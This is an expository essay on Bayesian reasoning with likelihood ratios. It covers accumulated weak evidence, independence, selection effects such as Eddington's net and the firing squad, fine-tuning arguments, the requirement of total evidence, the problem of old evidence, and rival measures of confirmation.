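Researchers often calculate only the likelihood ratio for the discriminating data. Balázs, Buckley and colleagues (2012) did so openly in *Should we still believe in constrained supersymmetry?* They compared the Standard Model, the established theory of the known particles, with a simple version of supersymmetry, which adds a partner for every known particle. To make the comparison fair, they added a dark matter particle to the Standard Model. Their discriminating data were recent results from two particle colliders and a dark matter detector, including early signs of the Higgs boson and searches that had found no partner particles.

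The new results cut the odds of supersymmetry against its rival by a factor of about 100. Balázs and colleagues did not calculate the odds on the older data, so readers must supply their own. A physicist who thought supersymmetry 10 times as probable as its rival on the older data should now prefer the rival, but one who thought it 10,000 times as probable should still prefer supersymmetry.

Some physicists thought the older data favoured this version of supersymmetry by much more than that. In *The little-hierarchy problem is a little problem*, Fowlie (2015) considered the weak scale, the energy that sets the masses of the W and Z particles. He argued that, on his assumptions, the Standard Model makes the measured value extraordinarily improbable because it leads physicists to expect an enormously higher one, while supersymmetry makes the measured value far less surprising. He concluded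 that physicists should have about thirty orders of magnitude more faith in this version of supersymmetry than in the Standard Model, even after the failed searches. If he is right, losing two orders of magnitude makes little difference.

Fowlie's opponents reply that the Standard Model makes no such prediction, and that the huge corrections behind the supposed prediction are an artefact of how they are calculated. Without those corrections, most of the advantage from the older data disappears, and a factor of 100 could be decisive. Both sides can accept the calculation by Balázs and colleagues and still disagree about which theory is more probable.

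### How small differences accumulate

The remaining evidence usually consists of many items, and people tend to judge them one by one. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally probable and there are twenty items of remaining evidence, each 0.9 times as probable on H1 as on H2. Someone who examined any one of them alone would reasonably call it neutral. But 0.9 to the twentieth power is about 0.12, so together the items favour H2 by more than 8 to 1. Discriminating data with an L of 12 would only just outweigh them, and four more such items would make H2 the more probable hypothesis.

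Turing measured evidence in *decibans*. A deciban is a tenth of a factor of 10 on a logarithmic scale, so a ratio of 10 is worth 10 decibans and a ratio of 5 to 4 is worth about one. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, wrote that a deciban or half a deciban is about the smallest change in evidence that human intuition can perceive. A ratio of 0.9 is worth 0.46 of a deciban, just below that limit, but twenty of them add up to 9.2 decibans. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Anyone who doesn’t agree must be a Marxist!* points out that this estimate of the limit rests on the code-breakers' experience, not on experiments. The sum doesn't depend on where the limit is.

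Small differences in opposite directions tend to cancel, but they can add up when most of them favor the same hypothesis. If we know only that each of twenty likelihood ratios lies between 0.9 and 1.1, their product could be anywhere from 0.12 to 6.7. It is safer to keep a running product, or to judge the remaining evidence in a few large groups.

### Why D must be judged given R

The last factor in the formula is the likelihood ratio for D *given* R, and leaving out R can change the answer completely. For example, two coins might lie under two cups. According to H1, someone has arranged the coins so that they always match, while according to H2 they never match. On both hypotheses, each coin shows heads half the time.

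Lifting the two cups reveals two heads, which are impossible if the coins never match, so H2 is false. Multiplying the ratios for each head considered alone misses this, because each head had a probability of 1/2 on either hypothesis, and the product of the ratios is therefore 1. The second head must be assessed given the first. If R is the first head and D the second, P(D | H1 & R) is 1 and P(D | H2 & R) is 0. If H1 instead made a match nine times as probable as a mismatch, and H2 the reverse, the two heads would favour H1 by 9 to 1.

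In the missing car keys example, the neighbour's phone call added no further evidence once the owner had seen the car. The second coin, however, provides evidence only when considered together with the first.

Multiplying separate ratios is safe when the items are independent under each hypothesis. Turing specified this in his example of the dead man. Once the cause of death was known, having a ground-floor bedroom was to make dying in bed no more probable. In D'Agostini's example, a particle detector correctly flags 95 per cent of muons and wrongly flags 2 per cent of pions, in a beam with nine pions for every muon. The odds that a flagged particle is a muon are 5.3 to 1. If a second, independent detector also flags it, the odds rise to about 250 to 1. But if both detectors flag the same muons and the same unusual pions, the second flag leaves the odds at 5.3 to 1.

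Items can be independent under one hypothesis and not under the other. *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods* (2013) considers two instruments that measure the same quantity with small, unrelated errors. For example, if a room is exactly 20 degrees, one thermometer's error gives no clue to the other's, so the two readings are independent. If we know only that the room is not 20 degrees, a first reading of 25 makes a second reading near 25 very probable.

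The Vigenère cipher, which shifts every letter in a column of text by the same number of places in the alphabet, has a similar feature. Turing tested a shift by multiplying together one factor for each letter in the column. But if that shift is wrong, the letters still share some other shift, so each one gives information about the next. Turing acknowledged that treating the letters as independent was not quite correct, but considered it a useful approximation. A rough score was good enough to pick out the right shift from 26.

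### The order of counting

The chain rule gives the same total in any order, so D can come before R:

P(D & R | H) = P(D | H) × P(R | H & D)

D'Agostini gets the same probabilities of cheating whether he counts all the wins at once or updates after each one. *A Bayes Factor Framework for Unified Parameter Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2024) shows that the same holds for data that arrive in batches.

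The separate factors, however, depend on the order. Balázs and colleagues describe two searches, one of which rules out only possibilities that the other also rules out. Suppose a theory allows a new particle ten possible masses, all equally probable, and its rival has no such particle. A strong search would find the particle at any of six masses, and a weak search at three of those six. Both find nothing, as the rival predicted. If the strong search comes first, its ratio is 0.4 and the weak search then contributes a ratio of 1. If the weak search comes first, its ratio is 0.7 and the strong search then contributes 4/7, or about 0.57. The product is 0.4 in either order.

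The strength of the evidence from the weak search therefore depends on what someone already knows. Its ratio is 0.7 for someone who has not heard of the strong search and 1 for someone who has. Scientists who claim that a new result has badly damaged a theory need to say which earlier results they have already counted.

Good used the fixed total to check human judgement. A juror, for example, could estimate the odds of guilt given all the evidence, then estimate them again by multiplying the odds given one part of it by a factor for the rest. If the answers differ, at least one estimate is wrong. Good also suggested imagining that the evidence had arrived in a different order, since the order in which people hear it is "not entirely relevant".

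### When the remaining evidence can be dropped

Counting D first also shows when a reasoner can leave R out of the comparison. The total likelihood ratio is the ratio for D alone times P(R | H1 & D) / P(R | H2 & D). R makes no difference exactly when this second ratio is 1, which means R is equally probable on both hypotheses *once D is known*. Statisticians then call D *sufficient*, because it gives the same ratio as all the evidence. Good suggested that sufficiency might be what courts mean by "the whole truth and nothing but the truth", although he thought they could demand only an approximation to it.

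R must be neutral given the rest of the evidence, not just by itself, because a finding's relevance depends on what is already known. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019) proves that, given a state of knowledge, a finding is irrelevant to a set of rival hypotheses exactly when it is equally probable on each of them. The first coin is irrelevant for someone who has seen neither coin, but decisive for someone who has seen the second.

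Some facts are easy to drop from the prior odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the conditions of an experiment, such as which instruments the researchers used. Before the result is known, these usually favor neither hypothesis. They may still affect how probable the result is, so they have to stay in that part of the calculation.

A person may also leave out evidence because it is too hard to use. A code-breaker's total evidence is every intercepted message. Turing noted that this evidence would usually make one key almost certain, but that nobody could calculate the answer directly. He recommended working from a part of the evidence that makes the calculation manageable. The result is the correct probability given that part, but it is a good guide to the probability given all the evidence only if the omitted evidence is unlikely to reverse it.

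### Comparisons without numbers

People often cannot put figures on the three factors but can still agree that D is more probable, or much more probable, on H1 than on H2. The conclusion they can draw depends on what they can say about the remaining evidence.

| Before counting D | D is more probable on H1 | D is much more probable on H1 |
|---|---|---|
| H1 is at least as probable as H2 | H1 is more probable | H1 is much more probable |
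| H1 is nearly as probable as H2 | No verdict | H1 is more probable |
| H1 is much less probable than H2 | No verdict | No verdict |

If H1 is only nearly as probable as H2 on the remaining evidence, D can be more probable on H1 without putting H1 ahead. For example, an L of 1.05 and odds of 0.9 on the remaining evidence give posterior odds of 0.945, so H2 stays slightly ahead. The verdict in the right-hand column of the middle row requires "much more probable" to mean a ratio large enough to offset the lowest odds that "nearly" allows. If "nearly" includes odds as low as 1 to 2 and "much more probable" means at least ten times as probable, H1 leads by at least 5 to 1.

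A rough lower limit on each factor can replace an exact figure. *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods* (2014) gives an example in which Alice owns a double-headed coin and a coin that lands heads three times in four. Bob owns a fair coin and one that lands heads one time in three. Each gives Zoe one coin, and nobody else knows which. Zoe tosses one of the two, and it lands heads. The probability of heads is between 3/4 and 1 if the coin was Alice's, and between 1/3 and 1/2 if it was Bob's. The likelihood ratio for Alice's coin over Bob's is therefore between 1.5 and 3. If Zoe was equally likely to toss either coin, the probability that it was Alice's is between 0.6 and 0.75.

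The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar rule for a hypothesis that starts far behind. For example, if H2 starts out at most 1,000 times as probable as H1, evidence that favours H1 by more than 100,000 to 1 brings the probability of H2 below 1 in 100.

Geology provides an example of the case in the bottom right of the table, where strong data favour a hypothesis that is otherwise very improbable. In the first half of the twentieth century, geologists had two rival theories: continental drift, and an older theory that the continents had kept the positions they acquired as the Earth cooled and contracted. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and their mountain ranges and rock strata line up across the Atlantic. Both continents also have fossils of the same species, including the reptile *Mesosaurus*, that could not have crossed the ocean. Nobody could give exact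 likelihoods for this evidence, but it was plainly much more probable if the continents had once been joined.

Most geologists nevertheless dismissed drift until the 1960s, chiefly because they knew of no plausible way for continents to move across the ocean floor. They were weighing a large likelihood ratio against very low odds based on all the other evidence, and without more precise values for both, they could not tell whether the product favored drift. Geologists later worked out a plausible mechanism, convection, and found evidence for it. This raised the odds based on the other evidence, while the likelihood ratio for the coastlines, rocks and fossils could stay the same.

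## Deciding what is evidence and what is background

The three-factor formula leaves the background information K unstated, but often someone has to decide what K contains. For instance, a fact about how an observer got the data can count as another piece of evidence, with its own probability on each hypothesis, or it can go into the background, so that both likelihoods are conditional on it. This choice can turn a likelihood ratio of 1,000 into a ratio of 1.

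### Eddington's net

In 1939 the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington imagined a scientist who fishes the sea with a net of two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. Philosophers have since turned the story into a comparison of two hypotheses. *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* (Kotzen 2012) discusses a version in which a pond contains either mostly large fish or mostly small ones, and each cast of the net brings up exactly one fish. The angler casts once and catches a large fish.

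Suppose that 80 per cent of the fish are large on the "mostly large" hypothesis and 20 per cent on its rival. Catching a large fish then favours "mostly large" by 4 to 1. But the angler notices that the holes in his net are wide enough for small fish to escape. This net would bring up a large fish on either hypothesis, so the catch is no evidence about the pond.

Elliott Sober's way of allowing for the holes is to assume the observation process in both likelihoods. Let E be the observation and I the information about how the observer made it. On Sober's rule, E favours H1 over H2 exactly when

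P(E | H1 & I) > P(E | H2 & I)

With the wide holes in I, both likelihoods are 1 and the fish favours neither hypothesis, as it should.

### Kotzen's objections

Kotzen accepts this verdict but rejects the rule. One difficulty is deciding what to include in the background information I. If the angler uses a fine net, catching a large fish really is evidence for "mostly large". But the observation process includes both the fineness of the mesh and the fact that a large fish ended up in the net. If I includes that outcome, a large fish is certain on either hypothesis and the likelihood ratio is 1. By the same reasoning, no observation would be evidence for anything. Sober wants I to contain everything known about the process, while the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg would include only facts about what the observer could not have seen. Kotzen assumes that Sober means to leave out the outcome,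 but does not know what principle would exclude it.

Another objection uses a story from the philosopher John Leslie. A prisoner faces a firing squad whose members either intend to miss him or will fire at random in his direction. They fire, and he survives. If random fire would have spared him one time in 1,000, his survival seems to favour "they meant to miss" by 1,000 to 1. But he could not have observed anything if he had died. If the background information I includes the fact that he is there to make observations, he is certain to find himself alive on either hypothesis, and the ratio falls to 1. A bystander could have observed either outcome, so for him the ratio stays at 1,000. Kotzen finds it implausible that the two should draw different conclusions from what they both saw.

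Kotzen adds a case in which the person did not yet exist, since it might seem to matter that the prisoner was alive beforehand and could wonder about his chances. Doctors put a newly fertilised egg in a dish and then either stored it carefully or threw it around the laboratory. The adult who grew from that egg surely has some evidence that the doctors stored it carefully.

In Kotzen's remaining case, the angler has an assistant who knows what is in the pond and wants him to catch a fish of the more common size. The angler knows that the assistant will bring the wide-holed net if most of the fish are large and the fine one if most are small. He receives the wide-holed net and catches a large fish. Sober's rule still gives a ratio of 1, because the wide-holed net catches only large fish. But the angler can infer from the assistant's choice of net that most of the fish are large.

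### Treating the process as more evidence

Kotzen's replacement is to count I as "just another piece of evidence". On his rule, the observation and the process together favour H1 over H2 exactly when

P(E & I | H1) > P(E & I | H2)

The chain rule shows how this relates to Sober's comparison:

P(E & I | H1) / P(E & I | H2) = [P(I | H1) / P(I | H2)] × [P(E | H1 & I) / P(E | H2 & I)]

Sober's ratio is the last factor and Kotzen's is the whole product, so the two are equal exactly when P(I | H1) = P(I | H2), meaning that the observation process is equally probable on both hypotheses. These probabilities are equal in Eddington's story, since the contents of a pond do not ordinarily affect which net an angler owns, but they differ in the firing squad and assistant cases.

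The table gives the figures for five cases, assuming that the assistant is slightly careless and brings the net he intended nine times in ten. The ratios are for "mostly large" over "mostly small", except in the bottom row, where they are for "they meant to miss" over "they fired at random".

| Case | Ratio for I | Ratio for E given I | Ratio for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angler's own wide-holed net, large fish | 1 | 1 | 1 |
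| Angler's own fine net, large fish | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Assistant brings wide-holed net, large fish | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Assistant brings fine net, large fish | 1/9 | 4 | 4/9 |
| Prisoner finds himself alive | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

When the assistant brings the fine net, the two rules lead to opposite conclusions. The large fish favours "mostly large" by 4 to 1, but the net favours "mostly small" by 9 to 1. If the angler began with even odds, he should conclude that the fish are probably small.

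Kotzen's rule also removes the need to decide whether the proposition I should include the outcome E. If it does, I is equivalent to E together with some further fact J. "E and I" is then the same proposition as "E and J", so the ratio does not change.

Counting a fact in both the likelihoods and the prior odds distorts the posterior odds, and Kotzen's rule does not prevent this. Suppose the angler starts with even odds and the careless assistant brings the wide-holed net. Seeing the net moves the angler's odds to 9 to 1 for "mostly large", and seeing the fish then does not change them. He can get the same answer by multiplying even odds by Kotzen's ratio of 9, or by multiplying odds of 9 to 1 by Sober's ratio of 1. If he multiplies even odds by Sober's ratio, he leaves out the evidence from the net. If he multiplies odds of 9 to 1 by Kotzen's ratio, he counts the net twice and gets 81 to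 1. He can therefore treat a fact as background without changing the posterior odds, as long as his prior odds take account of it.

### What one piece adds and what the whole supports

In *Piecewise Versus Total Support* (2014), the philosopher Benjamin Jantzen says he thinks much of this dispute comes from confusing two questions: what a single piece of evidence adds to the rest, and which hypothesis the whole body of evidence supports. He writes that the likelihood approach gives "radically different answers" depending on which information counts as background and which as evidence, and that the ambiguity disappears once the questions are separated. In the notation above, P(E | H1 & I) / P(E | H2 & I) is the ratio for the first question, and P(E & I | H1) / P(E & I | H2) is the ratio for the second.

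This settles the case of the assistant. Once the angler has seen the net, the fish adds no further support for "mostly large", yet the net and the fish together strongly support it. Kotzen makes much the same point in reply to Sober's worry that the net is the real evidence and the fish is not. He agrees that the fish is no further evidence once the angler knows about the net. But he doesn't care which of them counts as the evidence, only whether the angler should now be more confident.

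The distinction also works for the firing squad, up to a point. Given that the prisoner is there to observe anything, his observation that he is alive adds nothing. The fact that he is there at all supports "they meant to miss" by 1,000 to 1. But a defender of Sober's rule can accept both statements and still deny that the prisoner may use the 1,000 to 1 figure, arguing that he has no odds that leave out his own survival. That is hard to believe, since the prisoner had such odds a minute before the shooting. The adult who was once an egg in a dish never had them, but can still work them out from what he learns about the doctors' habits. In other cases there may be no information to work them out from, and separating the two questions does not provide any.

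### The fine-tuning argument

Much of this literature grew out of one such case, the *fine-tuning argument*. Many physicists think that life could not exist if certain constants of nature, such as the strength of gravity, had been even slightly different. According to the argument, this favours the hypothesis that an intelligent designer set the constants over the hypothesis that mindless natural processes did. The argument can work even if a designer was unlikely to want life. If the chance of life-permitting constants were one in a hundred with a designer and one in a million without (both figures are invented), such constants would still be 10,000 times as likely with a designer.

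Critics reply that nobody could have observed constants that rule out observers. Kotzen calls this the objection from anthropic bias. On Sober's rule, the background I includes our existence and our ability to make observations. The likelihood of life-permitting constants is then 1 on both hypotheses, and the argument fails. On Kotzen's rule, our existence is part of the evidence. If the argument's other premises are right, our existence is more probable with a designer, so the ratio is still 10,000. On Jantzen's distinction, both calculations are correct. The constants add no further evidence for someone who has already taken the existence of living observers into account, but the constants and the observers together favour design.

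The remaining step is to choose the prior odds. Someone who asks "how probable is a designer, given everything I know apart from physics?" has already counted the existence of living things, and should not multiply by 10,000. To use the full ratio, that person must first say how probable a designer would be to a reasoner who did not know that any life existed. The adult from the egg could base the prior odds on the doctors' records, but there are no records of how often universes have designers.

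Kotzen therefore concludes only that one objection to the fine-tuning argument fails, and leaves open whether others succeed. One of these concerns the figure of one in a million. The constants could have taken infinitely many values, so "the vast majority of possible values" means something only after someone has chosen a way to measure ranges of values, and the likelihood depends on that choice.

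### Why use all the evidence?

Both camps appeal to the requirement of total evidence. Kotzen gives the example of a snake slithering towards you, which is some evidence that you are about to die. But if you can see that it is a corn snake, which is harmless, you should not reason from the vaguer fact that it is a snake.

The philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more knowledge if, as Keynes held, one based on less is not a mistake. In a three-page note published in 1967, Good answered that people who use more evidence can expect to make better decisions.

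Schurz (2025), in *The requirement of total evidence*, reconstructs Good's proof with an example about the weather. In a sunny region, the chance of rain tomorrow is 20 per cent. The chance is 95 per cent if the barometer has fallen and 15 per cent if it has not. A walker must decide today whether to pack an umbrella. Packing it has a value of 3 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, and leaving it at home has a value of 0. If he ignores the barometer, packing the umbrella has an expected value of 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so he leaves it at home.

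For the three chances of rain to fit together, the barometer must fall on one day in sixteen. The walker who intends to look at it can expect the following:

| Barometer | Probability | Value of packing | Value of not packing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has fallen | 0.0625 | 2.8 | 0 | Pack |
| Has not fallen | 0.9375 | −0.4 | 0 | Leave |

If he packed the umbrella whatever the reading, his average would be 0.0625 × 2.8 − 0.9375 × 0.4, which is −0.2 again. Splitting the days into two groups does not change the average value of a fixed choice. But the reading lets him make the better choice in each group, so his average is 0.0625 × 2.8, or 0.175, instead of 0.

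The general proof has the same two steps. First, dividing the possibilities according to what the evidence might be does not change the expected value of any fixed choice. Second, choosing the best option within each division has at least as high an expected value as the best fixed choice, and a higher one whenever some possible finding would change the decision. This holds whatever the person values, assuming that obtaining and using the evidence takes almost no resources and that the choice itself gives no clue to the circumstances that determine its value.

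Paul Horwich objected that the proof concerns practical decisions, not beliefs. Schurz replied that making a forecast is also an action, with an accuracy score as its payoff, so the proof applies to it unchanged. This seems right, although the benefit is only expected, as calculated from the person's own probabilities, and the barometer may still mislead on a particular day.

Patrick Suppes raised two other doubts in *Probabilistic inference and the concept of total evidence*. He noted that deductive logic has no requirement of total evidence, and that scientists often leave data out because using all of them would be too unwieldy. Deductive logic doesn't need the requirement because a valid conclusion stays valid when someone adds premises, whereas a probability can fall from 0.95 to 0.05 with new evidence. Good's condition about cost allows scientists to leave out unwieldy data, just as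 it allowed the code-breakers to work from part of their intercepts.

Laws against discrimination appear to conflict with the requirement more directly, since under them an employer must ignore an applicant's sex even if it is statistically relevant. Schurz argues that the conflict disappears if the employer considers the properties that directly affect how well someone does the job. If the job is lifting crates, for example, an applicant's sex gives no further information once the employer knows how strong the applicant is. The argument works to the extent that the employer knows those properties. If the employer has only a rough test of strength, sex may still be informative, and the reason for ignoring it has to be fairness.

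### Can evidence be too specific?

Epstein (2016), in *The Fine-Tuning Argument and the Requirement of Total Evidence*, argues that the requirement is false. One of his examples comes from the philosopher Roger White. Jane goes to sleep knowing that some number of players will each roll a pair of dice once, and that someone will wake her only if at least one of them rolls a double six. She wakes and infers that there were probably many players. The probability of at least one double six is 0.028 with one player and 0.64 with 36, so if those are the alternatives, waking favours 36 players by about 23 to 1.

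Epstein now has Jane give the name Asha to the player whose roll woke her. Jane then knows that Asha rolled a double six, which is more specific than knowing that somebody did. But Asha's chance of a double six was 1 in 36 however many others were playing, so the ratio for the specific fact is 1. Jane has apparently lost her evidence by inventing a name. The same thing happens at the pond when the angler with a fine net calls his large fish Asha. Asha was no more likely to swim into the net if the other fish were large than if they were small.

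Epstein concludes that people should sometimes ignore specific evidence. He proposes a *predesignation requirement*, which allows people to describe the result of a chance process only in terms available before the result came in. Jane could think about "a double six" in advance but not about Asha. In a variant of the story, each sleeper has a partner, and only that partner's double six will wake her. Jane can think about her own partner in advance, so the requirement allows the specific description, which gives the right answer. Her chance of waking was 1 in 36 whether or not there were other sleepers, so waking gives her no evidence about them.

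Two replies defend the requirement. Paul Draper, in *In Defense of the Requirement of Total Evidence* (2022), argues that on at least one very natural reading of it, neither of Epstein's counterexamples is genuine. Martin Barrett and Sober, in *The Requirement of Total Evidence* (2022), argue that Epstein's analysis of the example that interests them most is wrong.

A short calculation supports the defenders. Jane's evidence includes how she came to use the name. She would have woken and called somebody Asha whenever at least one player rolled a double six, which has probability 0.64 with 36 players and 0.028 with one, so the ratio is still 23. Likewise, the angler was certain to catch some fish and could name whichever one he caught, so he learned only that the fish in his net is large, and the ratio is still 4. If he had tagged one large fish beforehand and then caught it, the catch really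 would be neutral about the rest of the pond. These results come from using all the evidence, including how the description arose.

Epstein could insist that "Asha" now refers to a particular person and that the evidence is about her. But then the evidence includes the fact that she was playing. If the organisers had 36 people available and picked either all of them or one at random, she was certain to play in the larger game and had a 1 in 36 chance of playing in the smaller one. Cory Juhl (2005) and Draper and two co-authors (2007) defended the requirement along these lines. Epstein answers that no such link exists for the fish, since a fish comes from its own parents and isn't drawn from a pool of possible fish. This is a fair point about fish, but it has little force against dice players, who exist whether or not anyone invites them to play.

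Epstein is mainly concerned with a different fine-tuning argument, one for many universes instead of a designer. If a universe has one chance in a billion of permitting life, then a single universe will almost certainly not permit it, but among a billion universes there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. So the existence of a life-permitting universe strongly favours "many" over "one". White objected that we know something more specific, that *this* universe permits life, and that other universes do not make this any more probable.

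Epstein treats "this universe" and "I" as labels that became available only because of the result, like Asha's name. He would describe the evidence as "someone observes that some universe permits life", as an experimenter outside all the universes might. White thinks we are more like the sleeper with her own partner, because we could not have existed to observe a different universe. The comparison with an outside experimenter does not settle the disagreement, because an experimenter who watched all the sleepers would also be more likely to see somebody wake if there were many, yet Jane learns nothing about the others by waking in the variant with partners. The requirement of total evidence does not settle it either, because its defenders can justify Jane's inference about the dice players without saying how probable it was that we in particular would exist if there are many universes.

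### Old evidence

Carl Hempel and Suppes thought that the requirement of total evidence needed no separate defence, because it follows from the rules of probability. If someone is certain of a barometer reading F, then their probability for rain, P(R), equals P(R | F), so it already takes the reading into account. Schurz objects that this argument doesn't fit real people, who estimate a probability from whatever relevant facts they happen to recall. The same equality makes it hard to say that a known fact is evidence, because conditioning on the fact leaves the probability unchanged.

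The standard example, from the philosopher Clark Glymour in 1980, is the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers had known since 1859 that the planet's closest point to the Sun moves round slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. In November 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, accounted for the difference. Physicists regarded this as some of the best evidence for the theory. But by 1915 they were already certain of the fact, so P(D) was 1. If P(D) is 1, then "D and H" is exactly as probable as H, and

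P(D | H) = P(D & H) / P(H) = 1

for every hypothesis with a probability above zero. The likelihood ratio between Einstein's theory and Newton's is then 1, as it is for every other known fact and every pair of hypotheses. This is the angler's mistake of putting the outcome into I, on the largest possible scale.

Any useful likelihood for a known fact D must therefore come from background information that leaves D out. People often describe this as judging the likelihood "independently of D". The phrase has at least three possible meanings, each with a drawback. Statistical independence is not one of them, because it would make D irrelevant.

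The probability of the evidence D may mean the probability that the reasoner assigned to D before learning it. This works for a detective who hears about a fingerprint and remembers how likely she thought it was the day before. It does not work for Mercury's motion, because nobody in 1858 had a probability for that motion given general relativity, which did not exist yet. It also does not work for facts that people have known since childhood, such as that animals feel pain.

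The likelihood of D may also mean the probability that the reasoner *would* assign to D if he or she did not know it. The reasoner need never have been ignorant of D, but we have to decide what else he or she would not know. An astronomer who removes the motion of Mercury from the background but keeps the tables of the planet's positions has removed nothing, because the motion follows from the tables. If he removes the tables too, he may lose part of the case for Newton's theory. There is usually more than one way to remove a fact from a body of knowledge, and different ways can give different likelihoods.

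The third meaning is the probability that the hypothesis assigns to D, regardless of what anyone knows. Kotzen adopts this reading. If Mary has won a lottery three times in a row, her wins are very improbable if the lottery is fair and much more probable if someone has rigged it for her, even after everyone knows she won. The reading works well for lotteries, dice and physical theories that assign chances to events, but it is harder to apply to "George shot Dando" or "a designer set the constants", which assign no chances. Someone who shares Keynes's view can still say that D has a correct probability given the hypothesis and a suitable K, but then has to defend the existence of such probabilities. Bradley Monton, whom Kotzen cites, doubts that the problem is this easy to avoid.

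Daniel Garber proposed that the new evidence in 1915 was the discovery that general relativity *explains* the motion of Mercury. This discovery could raise the theory's probability even though the motion was already known. Richard Jeffrey's *Bayesianism with a Human Face* developed the idea further, as an account of "new explanation of common knowledge". The proposal requires dropping the usual mathematical assumption that a reasoner sees every logical consequence of a theory at once, which no real reasoner does. A more serious limitation is that it explains why confidence in the theory rose in 1915, which is not quite the same as explaining why the motion of Mercury supports the theory. A student who learns about the theory, the motion and the explanation in a single lecture today has no earlier opinion of the theory to revise, but the motion is still evidence for it.

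When comparing two hypotheses, the third meaning is the most useful if the hypotheses state chances, and the second is usually the best available if they do not. Either way, the prior odds must also leave out D. Suppose the owner of the missing keys sees the car in the drive before noticing the empty hook. He can still give the car a likelihood ratio of 25 for borrowing over theft by asking how often thieves and borrowers leave cars behind. But he must multiply that ratio by the odds that someone who had not looked outside would assign on seeing the empty hook, not by his own first impression, which he formed after seeing the car.

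## Measuring how far data favour one hypothesis over the other

The owner of the missing keys can use the likelihood ratio of 25 in two ways. The first is to multiply the prior odds by it to get the posterior odds, and anyone who accepts Bayes' theorem has to accept the result. The second is to treat the ratio as the strength with which the car in the drive favours borrowing over theft, which goes beyond the theorem and is disputed. Some Bayesians measure support differently, and on one of their measures the car supports theft slightly more than borrowing.

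### The Law of Likelihood

The philosopher Ian Hacking stated the *Law of Likelihood* in 1965, and the statisticians A. W. F. Edwards and Richard Royall later built accounts of evidence on it, an approach called likelihoodism. The qualitative part of the Law is the familiar definition of favouring, that D favours H1 over H2 exactly when P(D | H1) is greater than P(D | H2). The quantitative part is that the ratio of the two likelihoods measures how strongly D favours H1. To show what particular ratios mean, Royall used the example of an urn whose balls are either all white or half white and half black. Drawing three white balls in a row, with each ball put back before the next draw, favours "all white" by 8 to 1, which Royall called fairly strong evidence. Drawing five in a row favours it by 32 to 1, which he called strong evidence.

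*Qualitative Robust Bayesianism* treats the two parts as separate theses, and one can accept the first without the second. In a Durham thesis, Huang applies the Law to historical linguistics, where linguists can only compare likelihoods roughly. For example, Latin has *pater* where English has *father*. A *p* often weakens to an *f* as a language changes, while the reverse is rare, so the two words favour an ancestor that began with *p*, though no one could say by how much.

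Hacking himself came to doubt the quantitative part, objecting in 1972 that a given ratio does not represent the same amount of evidence in every application (recounted in Vieland 2016, *Measurement of Statistical Evidence*). Vieland agrees but thinks a suitable calibration could solve the problem. Bayesians have an easier answer, since a ratio of 8 multiplies the odds by 8 whatever the subject, but likelihoodists who refuse to assign odds cannot use it.

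They refuse because they want an account of evidence that is free of personal opinion. Royall distinguished three questions: what to believe, what to do, and how to interpret an observation as evidence. The Law applies only to the last and needs no priors. Titelbaum (2022), in *The Problem of the Priors and Alternatives to Bayesianism*, quotes an example from Sober that shows the appeal of such numbers. If both parents have the gene pair Aa, their child has a probability of 1/2 of having it too. That figure comes from Mendel's theory rather than a geneticist's personal opinion.

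The contrast between objective likelihoods and subjective priors is less sharp than this suggests. *QUOL*, a defence of a qualitative version of likelihoodism, points out that people sometimes disagree about likelihoods, while some priors are shared because they are based on past data. For example, a doctor can look up how often an infection occurs to get a prior, but nobody can look up the likelihood of life-permitting constants given a designer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* accordingly states a general version of the Law that applies to each person's probabilities, even where people disagree about the likelihoods.

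### Three measures of confirmation

Many Bayesians start from confirmation instead. They measure how far D changes the probability of each hypothesis and then compare the results. Three measures are common:

- the *difference measure*, P(H | D) − P(H)
- the *ratio measure*, P(H | D) / P(H)
- the *likelihood-ratio measure*, P(D | H) / P(D | not-H)

The last of these compares a hypothesis with its own negation, so it differs from the likelihood ratio of H1 against H2. The table shows all three for the car in the drive. This evidence lowers the probability of borrowing from 0.40 to 0.199 and of theft from 0.20 to 0.004.

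| Measure | Borrowing | Theft | Better supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | −0.201 | −0.196 | Theft |
| Ratio | 0.498 | 0.020 | Borrowing |
| Likelihood ratio against negation | 0.373 | 0.016 | Borrowing |

The car lowers the probability of both hypotheses, so the better supported one is the one whose probability falls less. Theft falls from 0.20 to almost zero, while borrowing falls slightly more, from 0.40 to about half that.

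The ratio measure can never disagree with the Law about which hypothesis does better. By Bayes' theorem it equals P(D | H) / P(D), and P(D) is the same for both hypotheses. Dividing 0.498 by 0.020 (before rounding) gives back the likelihood ratio of 25. The difference measure brings in the prior:

P(H | D) − P(H) = P(H) × [P(D | H) / P(D) − 1]

A hypothesis with a large prior can therefore score higher than its rival even if its likelihood is lower. The likelihood-ratio measure also depends on priors, because P(D | not-H) is an average weighted by them. In the keys example, this measure happens to agree with the Law.

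The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a theorem that explains why no measure can satisfy everyone. Given some modest assumptions, the Law holds only for the ratio measure and measures that always give the same ordering. The other two measures follow from rival principles:

- Suppose one fact is independent of another if H is true, and also if H is false. On the likelihood-ratio measure, the first fact then confirms H to the same degree whether or not the second is already known.
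- Suppose someone widens a hypothesis from "A" to "A or B", where A and B exclude each other. On the difference measure, the wider hypothesis gets more support than A exactly when the evidence raises the probability of B.

Each principle sounds reasonable, and no two of the three are compatible.

Philosophers have tried to choose between the measures by testing them on examples. Roche discusses one from George Schlesinger in *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure*. An inspection raises the probability of a crash for a very safe type of aircraft from one in a billion to 1 in 100. In a separate case, odd weather raises a soldier's risk of dying in a glider landing from 26 to 27 per cent. The difference in probability is about 0.01 in both cases, although the inspection is surely much stronger evidence. The ratio measure gives a score of 10 million for the inspection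 and 1.04 for the weather.

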